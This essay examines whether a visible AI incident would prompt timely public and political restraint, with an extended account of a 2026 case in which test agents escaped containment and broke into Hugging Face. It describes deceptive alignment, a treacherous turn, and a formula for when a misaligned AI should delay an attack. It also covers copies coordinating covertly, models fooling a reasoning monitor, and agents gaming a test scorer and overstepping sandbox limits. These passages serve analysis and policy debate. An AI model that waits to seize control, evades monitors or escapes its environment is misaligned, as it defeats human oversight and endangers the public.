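# Whether an AI warning shot would mobilize the public in time

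## What a warning shot is and what the hope requires

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is a visible AI incident, short of an irreversible catastrophe, that could make people take larger AI risks seriously. The larger risks are mostly existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Neither has happened, and the harm AI does today looks small by comparison, so people who worry about these risks have had to rely on argument. Many of them expect that argument won't be enough and that governments will act only after something has visibly gone wrong.

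Some people go further and count on a warning shot to prompt action. In *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* (2026), a worried observer of AI progress recalls the old assumption: "We'll have some sort of warning shot and politicians will wake up." The observer now doubts it, partly because political groups that live in separate information worlds may not recognize the same event as a warning. In *Warning shots a theory* (2026), a newsletter writer reports hearing from many people who hope for a shock on the scale of Chernobyl or the September 11 attacks. The writer rightly calls this grim. But someone can expect a disaster without hoping for one, and still hope that some good comes of it. That attitude deserves serious consideration.

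### Where the term comes from, and three ways to use it

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in an online guide to AI risk, traces the term to "What failure looks like", a 2019 article by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In its fairly pessimistic scenario, AI systems run more and more of the economy and the state, and some of them seek influence while looking harmless. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company disappears with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists when its operators try to switch it off. Most people would understand the danger in a general way, but its size would be hard to determine and prevention might be expensive, so Christiano thought society might not manage a response before it had a clear warning shot. He added that if people get good at stopping small failures early, there may be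 no medium-sized ones to learn from, a point that later users of the term often leave out.

The metaphor comes from military and police practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control over AI describes a warning shot in that setting as a last-ditch effort before escalation, and adds that police agencies rarely authorize it. The institute itself uses the phrase differently, for a set of indicators that would alert officials to a possible loss of control. The metaphor is misleading in one respect, because someone who fires a real warning shot wants the other side to understand it, whereas nobody sends an AI incident as a message, and people may not read it as one.

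Writers on AI use the term in at least three ways. In the broadest sense, a warning shot is any AI-caused event that raises concern, even if it does no harm. AISafety.info gives the example of an AI system that tries to break out of its safeguards but is caught before it succeeds. This is a warning shot in the broad sense but not in the narrow sense, which requires something like mass death. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also defines the term narrowly. Its entry reserves "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that makes people more concerned about future ones, and uses "warning sign" for anything milder, including a very persuasive book. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build advanced AI, describes something close to this, a limited disaster that serves as a "Chernobyl moment".

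The third use defines the event by its effect. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong in 2020, asked for events that would change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were then sceptical of existential risk from AI. The example was an AI system about as smart as a very smart politician, which tries to take over the world and gets as far as North Korea before people stop it. One reply objected that this standard was very high, and that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning shot for existential risk from pandemics. The discussion then turned to smaller events that convince perhaps 10% of sceptics, and to the idea that a series of minor events could have the same effect as one big one. Another proposal defines a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop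 AI development.

The definition matters because two people can agree on every fact while one says that warning shots have already happened and the other says that there may never be one. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a warning shot in the broad sense, but the world hasn't had one in the narrow sense. And if the definition requires that most policymakers be persuaded, then asking whether a warning shot would persuade them is pointless, because the answer is yes by definition.

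The essayist Gwern develops this last point in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, arguing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may see a warning where another sees a small bug that the company has already patched, so someone who promises to worry about AI once there is a warning shot hasn't said what evidence would convince them. Gwern also thinks that a warning shot has to be harmless, which is the opposite of the EA Forum's requirement. When soldiers at a checkpoint kill the people in an approaching car, nobody calls the shots that killed them warning shots.

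Gwern is right that defining a warning shot by its effect is circular. From here on, the term means an incident that *could* change minds, judged by what it shows about AI. Whether it does is a question for observation. The incident can be harmless or harmful, but it must be visible and not irreversible.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of warning shots in the history of other technologies, describes two related terms. A fire alarm creates common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable, so nobody has to be the first to look foolish. A Sputnik moment is a shock that makes a country change course, typically because a rival turns out to have a technology that it lacks. The same event could be a warning shot to one audience and a Sputnik moment to another.

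### Some distinctions

Not every AI incident is a warning shot, and some events that could serve as warning shots are never counted as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reviews the competing definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm" alongside harm to people, property or the environment, so it can cover near-misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Recent regulation tends to use narrower categories tied to harm. A company may therefore have no duty to report an internal near-miss, which can't mobilize the public if the public never hears about it.

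Warning shots also differ in strength. A weak one shows a system misbehaving with little harm, like a cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug even though it has enough information to predict that its owner would object. A strong one shows a serious attempt to cause harm or escape human control, such as an AI system trying to take over a data centre before its operators stop it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. One view is that weak shots raise caution only moderately, so even a long series of them would change little. On this view, people who expect "warning shots" mostly expect weak ones but implicitly assume the response that a strong one would get. The opposing view is that even modest real-world failures would make institutions much more careful, if they weren't careful already.

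Warning shots also differ in who or what did the harm. Misuse is harm done by a person using an AI system as a tool. Misalignment means that the system itself pursues something its developers and users did not want. Loss of control occurs when a misaligned system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot promptly stop it. People may draw the wrong lesson about one kind of incident from another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), give an example in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies could reply that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. The public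 may then learn nothing about misalignment, despite an enormous death toll.

The last distinction is between fast and slow takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* restates Christiano's economic definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be unlike anything in economic history. Larsen thinks the definition is arbitrary and complains that people add unstated assumptions to it, such as that people in a slow takeoff have recognized what is happening. The complaint is fair here. A slow takeoff leaves more time for incidents and for responses to them, but people disagree about whether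 anyone would use that time.

### Why the hope is reasonable

Safety rules in other fields often followed accidents. The AI Impacts catalogue lists many examples, including the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, after which a 1990 US law phased in double hulls for tankers. A single spill led legislators to act on a risk they had neglected while it was hypothetical. It is at least plausible that a demonstrated AI failure would likewise lead them to take up proposals that now look extreme.

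Limited failures are also more likely than total ones, at least on the ordinary view of technology. It takes less ability to embezzle from an employer than to overthrow a government. If many AI systems with uneven abilities do many jobs, some will probably try things they aren't capable of. The reply to the 2020 question quoted above forecast that AI employees would embezzle, AI assistants would threaten and manipulate their users, and AI soldiers would desert, with periodic blow-ups that would make it clear to most people that there was a serious problem. If so, the world would have several chances to learn from limited failures before a total one.

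After an AI accident, engineers may learn what to fix, or the public may learn that it should demand a stop. Yudkowsky and Soares use the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts, as an example of engineers learning. NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaky cooling line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. They argue that AI companies can't do this, because when a model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, and nobody finds out what went wrong inside. If that is right, engineers mostly can't use an accident to make AI safe, and safety depends almost entirely on a political response.

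A shock may also be unnecessary, so a warning shot's poor chance of working doesn't mean that restraint is unlikely. *Warning shots a theory* argues that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026 without a catastrophe, that job losses could create the political will on their own, and that politicians have a motive to act that they lacked with most past hazards, because AI could kill them too. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before they had seen one explode. A commenter replied that most people's beliefs are emotional and change only when something visceral happens.

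### Eight conditions, six steps

People who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development have listed eight conditions that a successful warning shot must meet.

- Likely: the event is plausible, given what people now know about AI.
- Timely: it comes while an effective preventive response is still possible.
- Visceral: it makes an impression, and people outside the field notice.
- Sudden: it happens over a short time, so that society experiences a moment and doesn't just get used to a new normal.
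- Unexpected: it falls well outside what its audience thought plausible, and so forces a rethink.
- Attributed to AI: people see AI as the cause, whether or not it really was.
- Causing backlash: it creates hostility to further AI development, not enthusiasm for it.
- With a response available: a well-formed policy is ready, and so are well-placed people to push it.

A big disaster doesn't automatically meet these conditions. A pandemic that somebody made with the help of AI would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. But it might be hard to trace to AI, since scientists have not even settled where COVID-19 came from, and it might not turn people against AI, since AI would probably help to find the treatment. The last condition, having a proposal ready, is easy to underrate. A shock often opens a policy window, a short period in which people who already have a proposal can get it passed, even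 if it was stuck before. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the US invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks. Some officials already wanted to invade, and the attacks gave them an excuse, although Iraq's government had little to do with them. They think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in several governments are ready beforehand.

For the question of public mobilization the eight conditions boil down to a chain of six steps.

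1. A visible incident happens early enough to matter.
2. The public and officials blame AI for it. This judgement of what or who caused the incident is its attribution.
3. It moves the public, which means raising the issue's salience (how much it weighs with people against other issues) as well as changing what they think.
4. People don't shrug it off. The danger here is normalization, the process by which repeated incidents without disaster come to be treated as ordinary.
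5. The reaction leads to restraint, meaning that governments or companies slow, limit or stop the development of more capable AI, and do not speed it up or settle for defending against its effects.
6. Restraint takes hold before the point of no return, the moment after which no response could prevent the catastrophe, even if the harm has not yet happened.

Step 1 combines "likely" and "timely." An incident that is visceral, sudden and unexpected is more likely to meet steps 3 and 4, and having a response available helps with the last two steps. Step 6 goes beyond the original list, because an incident can happen early enough and still start a legislative process that finishes too late.

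### The chain in numbers

To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose each of the six steps has a 70% chance of going well, given that the earlier steps went well. That sounds generous for any one step, but a single incident would have only about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) of making it through all six.

There may be more than one incident, however. If there are five, and each independently has about an 88% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 0.88⁵, or about 53%. That leaves about a 47% chance that at least one succeeds. So a sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps for one incident and a hopeful person who considers several incidents can both be reasoning correctly from the same figures.

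The result depends heavily on the 70% figure. At 90% a step, one incident succeeds 53% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 98%. At 50% a step, those chances fall to less than 2% and about 8%. Nobody knows these probabilities to within twenty points, so the calculation can't settle the question, but it does show how modest disagreements about each step lead to large disagreements about the outcome.

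The assumption of independence is surely false, since earlier warning shots may make later ones more or less likely to succeed. A failed warning shot may educate people, and it can leave behind journalists who know the subject and a draft bill. If each failure adds five percentage points to the next incident's chance, so that 12% becomes 17%, then 22%, and so on, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds rises from 47% to just over 70%. But people may also respond less to later incidents because they have heard the warnings before and survived. If each failure halves the next incident's chance, the chance of at least one success drops to a little over 20%.

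The outcomes of incidents can also be correlated even if the incidents don't influence each other. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely. In one, each incident has a 24% chance of success. In the other, takeoff is so fast that no response can finish in time, so the chance is zero. The average chance for a single incident is still 12%, but the chance that at least one of five succeeds is now about 37%, because extra attempts don't help in the second scenario.

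## Whether a visible failure would come before an irreversible one

Boilers and aircraft fail when a part gives way, whether or not anyone is watching, so engineers usually see small failures before large ones. A capable AI system with a goal of its own could predict how people would react if they saw it misbehave, and act differently as a result. The first step of the chain, an incident that comes early enough, is therefore more doubtful for AI than for other technologies.

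### Why a capable system might wait

Suppose an AI system has picked up a goal its developers did not intend, and can tell they would retrain or delete it if they noticed. It would lose its chance to pursue that goal if it moved against them and failed. It loses little by behaving well, and people tend to give well-behaved systems more access. It therefore has a reason to behave well until it expects to win, and until then nobody can tell it from a safe system by its behavior. If it judges the moment correctly, its first serious attempt succeeds and cannot be reversed, so the world never gets a strong warning shot.

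In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People sensibly conclude that smarter AI is safer. This holds until some system is smart enough to have a strategy, after which more intelligence makes things worse. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. This scenario is bleaker than one with no incidents at all, because people respond to each incident by building a more capable system and become less cautious.

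A system could become dangerous without having planned to from the start. Bostrom describes one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving good service, until it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Early tests would find no hidden plan because the system would not yet have one. Bostrom also suggests that a system might deliberately malfunction in some reassuring way, so that the engineers who shut it down put too much trust in a successor with similar goals. That seems far-fetched for today's systems, but it means that an apparent warning shot could itself mislead people.

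Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." If people survive a clear AI disaster, they argue, the system that caused it was almost certainly much dumber than a superintelligence. They also deny that harm grows in proportion to ability. They say an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

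An AI system would do better to wait before attacking if (1 − q) × p₂ > p₁, where p₁ is its chance of success if it acts now, p₂ is its chance if it acts later, and q is the chance that someone exposes, retrains or replaces it in the meantime. For illustration, if its chance of success were 10% now and 50% in a year, it should wait unless q were above 80%. The formula leaves out the option of never attacking, which could appeal to a system that gets much of what it wants by cooperating. Most of the dispute is about whether a system could estimate these chances at all and how large q would be.

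### Many copies with one flaw

If developers replace their models every few months, q looks high, and a misaligned system would have to act quickly. But replacement might not matter much to the system if its successors resemble it, and in 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be very alike. Training a large model costs far more than running it, so whoever trains one can afford to run many copies. Most other organizations would find it cheaper to license that model than to train their own, and the few competitors would probably copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers would also use each generation of models to help build the next, which could pass on any flaws.

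If so, the systems in use would be either nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. Hubinger was particularly worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal. A lone deceptive model might act too soon because a rival could move first or its developers could replace it with a model that has other goals. But if the rival and the replacement are both near-copies with the same goal, neither threatens that goal. In the formula above, q falls towards zero. The copies could wait for the best moment and then all act at once, which would be much harder to recover from than a single system going wrong. Even if takeoff were slow and involved many companies, there might be no warning.

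Hubinger's main critic in the discussion that followed first disputed the premise that AI systems would be alike. Companies might share algorithms but would fine-tune their models on different data for different jobs, and alignment probably depends on that fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly tells it which task to do and leaves its underlying goal alone. The critic also pointed out that humans are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Even identical systems can conflict if each wants something for itself.

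The critic's more important objection was about ability. For there to be no warning at all, AI systems taken together would have to jump straight from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out a coordinated takeover. The critic agreed that a sudden jump would mean fewer warnings, but saw no reason why a shared flaw would cause such a jump. If a thousand copies of a system were all bad at deception, somebody would catch some of them.

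The critic listed several ways a warning could happen. A system too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned might do something bad that obviously foreshadows worse. A misaligned system might try to deceive people and fail, or try a plan that was unlikely to work because its developers were about to replace it. A researcher or another AI system might also expose a misaligned system. The critic thought that similarity between systems made exposure by another AI less likely but had little effect on the other possibilities. Hubinger thought it also made failed deception and desperate plans less likely, because systems acting together are less likely to fail, and a system has no reason to be desperate if its replacement shares its goals. Hubinger expected developers to find models too clumsy to hide during training and not release them.

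Another participant then defended Hubinger's conclusion without relying on similarity between systems. They distinguished three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether one is yet able to take over. All three can grow smoothly, and the first takeover attempt will still succeed if the abilities to deceive and to judge one's own strength mature before the ability to take over. Similarly, a ship's crew may grow a little more discontented every week, but sensible mutineers keep quiet until there are enough of them to take the ship.

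I think this defence works. The critic more or less conceded it for world takeover, agreeing that there may be no failed attempt before a successful one, but didn't think anyone could learn much about the future from that point.

That remark shows that the two sides meant very different things by "warning shot." The critic counted anything that could lead experts to agree on the danger, including a deception found in a laboratory. The defender had been thinking of events that would alarm people who ignore evidence, and assumed these would require a death or the loss of millions of dollars. Hubinger's own definition fell in between, requiring a model in use to cause obvious real-world harm because of the flaw in question.

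The critic gave rough probabilities that assume gradual progress and apply only if nobody has solved the problem in practice by the time AI systems capable of such harm are doing a lot of work.

| Severity | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with some damage | An assistant pretends it can't use a scheduling tool because it has always used email | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI system knowingly runs a Ponzi scheme that its designers would not approve | 90% |
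| Major, and huge news | An AI system blows up a building and hides the plan from its own users | 60% |
| Strong | An AI system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

These are one person's guesses, and the critic described the 20% as mostly a refusal to rule the event out. Still, they show that much of the disagreement was about what "warning shot" means. Someone who is nearly certain there will be weak shots and someone who doubts there will be a strong one can agree on every row of the table. The remaining disagreement is about the middle rows. Hubinger expected that by default no deceptive model would cause obvious harm in use before it was too late, while the critic thought such harm likely. The critic and the defender also disagreed about how much caution weak shots would produce.

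### Systems that attack too early

The mutiny comparison assumes the mutineers judge their chances well, but among many hidden plotters, the first to act will tend to be the one that most overrates its chances. One sceptic of sudden takeover illustrated this with a toy model in which a thousand AI systems are secretly preparing to attack. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten years, and most of the systems are roughly right, with estimates that average ten and have a standard deviation of two. But the first attack typically comes after a little under four years, from the system that most underestimates the time it needs, and it presumably fails.

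The chance of an early attack depends heavily on the number of independent plotters. Each has an even chance of guessing too low, so the chance that none of them does is ½ⁿ for n independent systems. That is about one in a thousand for ten systems and one in eight for three. If a thousand copies of one model all make the same estimate, they count as a single plotter, and the chance that they don't attack early rises to one in two. Hubinger's point about similarity therefore seriously weakens this argument, even though it gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in ability.

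Another weakness of the model is that each system guesses once and never revises. A real system could keep learning while it waited, and would probably correct its wildest guesses. The result also depends on how fast systems improve. In a version where developers release new systems over fifty years, and the preparation needed falls from a hundred years to one, the early systems are still preparing when a later and more accurate one succeeds. Starting from seventy years instead of a hundred makes the first attack premature again. Because the conclusion reverses so easily, the model is weak as a forecast, though its basic point about overconfidence stands.

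Three other reasons to expect early failures are stronger than the simulation. Current AI systems have very uneven abilities, so one could be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at predicting what governments would do. Frequent retraining also gives a misaligned system a reason to gamble, unless it expects its successors to share its goals. Finally, some systems might value success so highly that they would accept terrible odds, as low as one in a million in the sceptic's example.

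A system can also be caught because it wrongly thinks nobody is watching, which is a much narrower mistake than misjudging its chances against the whole world. Developers could add a layer of security that the model doesn't know about and catch it copying its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to a place it wrongly thinks is outside their control. They could also watch for software flaws that became public only after its training ended, and find it planting one to help itself escape. A case like that would be a strong warning shot without much harm, but the evidence would have to be very clear. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has already reported that Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights in an artificial test that made it easy, and few people outside the field noticed.

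An early failure could also reassure people. If the AI that is worst at predicting its chances of success attacks first, its attack may be so inept that the public concludes rogue AI is no great threat. A series of increasingly competent attacks would be harder to dismiss, but that would require a fair number of AIs plotting independently.

### The point of no return

Even a strong warning shot is useless if it comes after the point of no return, and people may pass that point without noticing because the harm may come much later. Similarly, vaccination soon after a bite almost always prevents rabies, but once symptoms appear the disease is almost always fatal.

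Nobody knows at what point an AI failure would become irreversible. It might be when a system can copy itself across the internet and keep itself running faster than people can remove it. That could happen while the economy is growing and most users are pleased with their assistants. It could also happen gradually, as institutions come to depend on systems they can't switch off, and the last chance to reverse course could then pass without a newsworthy event.

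Demanding very strong evidence before acting is risky. One researcher, asked what would change their mind, said an AI taking control of a data centre, and by then it may well be too late. A study from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and looked for the finding that would change their views most. The strongest candidate was evaluators finding an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but even this would have raised the sceptics' probability of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 1%. Few people would halt an industry over a 1% risk they had only just come to believe in.

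Some apparent warnings would come only after the failure had become irreversible. The critic in the Hubinger exchange excluded from the 20% any takeover attempt that other AI systems defeat, arguing that humans would by then have lost meaningful control. An engineered pandemic could also serve as a warning, but if it overwhelmed governments while AI development continued, they could lose the time they needed to act on it.

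### What the incidents of 2026 settle

Weak warning shots have happened in real systems. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI used the term "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic reported in September that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The prediction that AI would show no visible misbehaviour before a catastrophe was wrong, although people who argued the case more carefully never predicted that.

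The Hugging Face case also bears on whether copies of a model would act together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents managed to communicate even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of one unreleased model. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which weakens the objection that identical systems would each look out for themselves. Yet OpenAI also found agents that refused to take part and others that got in each other's way. The case makes Hubinger's expectation that copies would cooperate easily more plausible than it was in 2020, but it doesn't support the expectation that they would all act at once, and so smoothly that no one could recover.

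The agents also misread their situation badly. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the program that scored their test, because they thought it would check how they had obtained their answers. According to OpenAI, the program didn't check this, and the effort did nothing for their scores. The agents could find unknown flaws in other companies' software and still misunderstood their own test. In these models, at least, the ability to do damage arrived before good judgement about when to use it, as the argument from failed early attacks predicts.

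But the models were trying to pass a test, not to take over anything. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation under the same title, notes that their behavior only rarely seemed aimed at deceiving humans, as opposed to the automated scorer. Anthropic likewise found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents and no goal beyond the assigned task. These findings are reassuring about those models, but much less so about a system that plans ahead, because such a system would also avoid doing anything suspicious while it was weak.

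Reading a model's written reasoning might reveal such a system, but Anthropic's experience is discouraging. In July the company said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation, as their reasoning repeatedly stated. By September it had concluded that the reasoning was biased, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. When it tested new monitoring software on the most serious case, the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor as well. Examining the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. If investigators still can't say with confidence, after months of study, what a reckless model believed, they are unlikely to recognize a patient one from its good behaviour.

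## The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the response to it

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No employee told them to attack it, and OpenAI did not work out what had happened until nine days after the break-in. The incident is the closest so far to the warning shot that people had predicted, and it was big enough that companies and legislators had to respond.

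### How it happened

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives a model a piece of software with a known flaw, which it must exploit to retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to the versions it sells. Wijk and colleagues attribute roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in use, and most of the rest to the unreleased research model. The agents used previously unknown flaws in an internal software service to reach the internet, then combined leaked credentials with more unknown flaws to take over some of Hugging Face's servers.

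| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in OpenAI's internal software store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 4–8 | Agents overload the store and it goes down. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes the tests, and agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–12 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and gain wide access |
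| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it makes the connection to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI admits that its models did it |

These dates come mostly from OpenAI, whose own account shows that it had at least two chances to stop the agents. The team that saw the message board in May did not get the news to the people who handled the July outage, who rebuilt the store, wiped the board without understanding what it was, and let the tests continue.

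The public first learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company had told law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. It guessed that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open one with no restrictions. Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the attacker and called the incident unprecedented.

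It is doubtful that the law required OpenAI to tell anyone about the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the case to argue for stronger duties to share information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted much more detail than the company gave at first, "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

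### The harm

The measured harm was small. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also put some private test data into a public dataset. The agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, though in two of those accounts they only read data.

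OpenAI's own network may have fared worse. By July 19 the agents had full administrator access to one of its research clusters, although the company reports no effect on customer data. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Hugging Face's engineers counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, and Fortune (2026) reports that most failed. One engineer noticed that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the cloud system, it set an option that only simulates the result. The agents seem to have been testing what they could do while taking some care not to break things.

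### Break-ins at other companies

Similar cases at three other developers soon became public. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had got into the systems of three companies.

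On October 9 Anthropic reported further, milder cases. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in telling them about the incident unacceptable.

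Anthropic's four break-ins are weaker evidence about containment than OpenAI's, because Anthropic had accidentally left its models online, while OpenAI's models had to defeat a barrier. But Anthropic's break-ins make it hard to treat the one in July as one company's bad luck. The research group METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

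### A kill switch bill that was already written

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also require large developers to keep the technical means to slow down or shut down their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

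The press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites the break-in by name, as well as the Commerce Department's use of an export law in June to force two Anthropic models off the market. But the draft of the bill is stamped July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to the public. So the break-in did not inspire the bill, but it gave the two legislators a very good time to introduce it, which is what people who prepare proposals for a policy window hope for.

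The bill's early drafting leaves it unclear whether the break-in would be covered. The bill applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", red-teaming being a deliberate attempt to find a system's weaknesses, and the break-in began inside a structured test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points this out, and adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the main model here was unreleased. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents were loose on the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as something that happens in a controlled environment. That might work, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Homeland Security could make rules to widen the set of companies and systems covered, but the bill doesn't let it widen the definition of an incident.

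The bill would also exempt nonpublic information that companies submit under it from federal and state freedom of information laws. This weakens the hope that incidents will mobilize the public, because officials might learn about the next near-miss within 15 days without voters ever hearing of it.

The bill would let the government stop a particular system after an incident, but it would not restrain AI development in general. Some of its backers argue that it would help the industry go faster. Moran said that AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared the bill to the brakes that let a car go fast. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, also supported the bill but wanted more.

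At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, which will bring more influence from January. A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, had not passed either. It too predates the break-in, having grown out of a June draft, and much of the argument over it is about whether federal rules should override state rules. *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), the announcement of an August event at CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes the escapes as increasing pressure on governments to act. The pressure was probably real, but four months after the break-in it had not produced a federal law.

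### The victim asks for disclosure and more open models

In an interview on August 2, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, drew a different lesson and called for a legal duty to disclose cyberattacks by AI agents (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Companies would have to publish what their engineers had asked the agents to do and each step the agents took, so that outsiders could tell whether a human, a system or the AI had made the mistake. The proposal responds directly to the incident and would cover what the kill switch bill leaves out.

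Delangue didn't endorse the kill switch when the interviewer asked about it. He argued that the trouble had come from unreleased models, so limiting releases or concentrating AI in a few companies would not help, and that it would be better to give more people the means to defend themselves. He held this view long before July, and in OpenAI's first statement he described the incident as proof of something Hugging Face had "long believed".

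When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. They used it to do in hours what they would have expected to take days.

On July 27, the chipmaker Nvidia and dozens of other firms launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open tools for cyber defence. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* uses the break-in as its main example and urges governments not to impose blanket restrictions on open models. It presents the break-in as a case of defenders who lacked good enough tools. It never mentions that the attacker was another AI company's model, although OpenAI had admitted that its own models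 were responsible.

Three days earlier, many of the same companies had signed an open letter promoting open-weight models. The letter had its own cause, though it is often treated as part of the same reaction. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, ties it to talk in Washington of a crackdown on Chinese AI and to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that its maker said rivalled the best American ones. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, sees both the letter and the alliance as an effort to head off restrictions after the break-in. That explanation fits the alliance well, but the release of Kimi K3 is enough to explain the letter, even if the break-in surely made the signatories more nervous.

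The incident supports the alliance's case less well than the launch suggests. Perrigo writes that Hugging Face could only detect the intrusion with an open model, but the company says its monitoring had already detected it and that it used the open model afterwards to interpret the logs. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Giving defenders trusted access is another remedy for the refusals, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for this within days.

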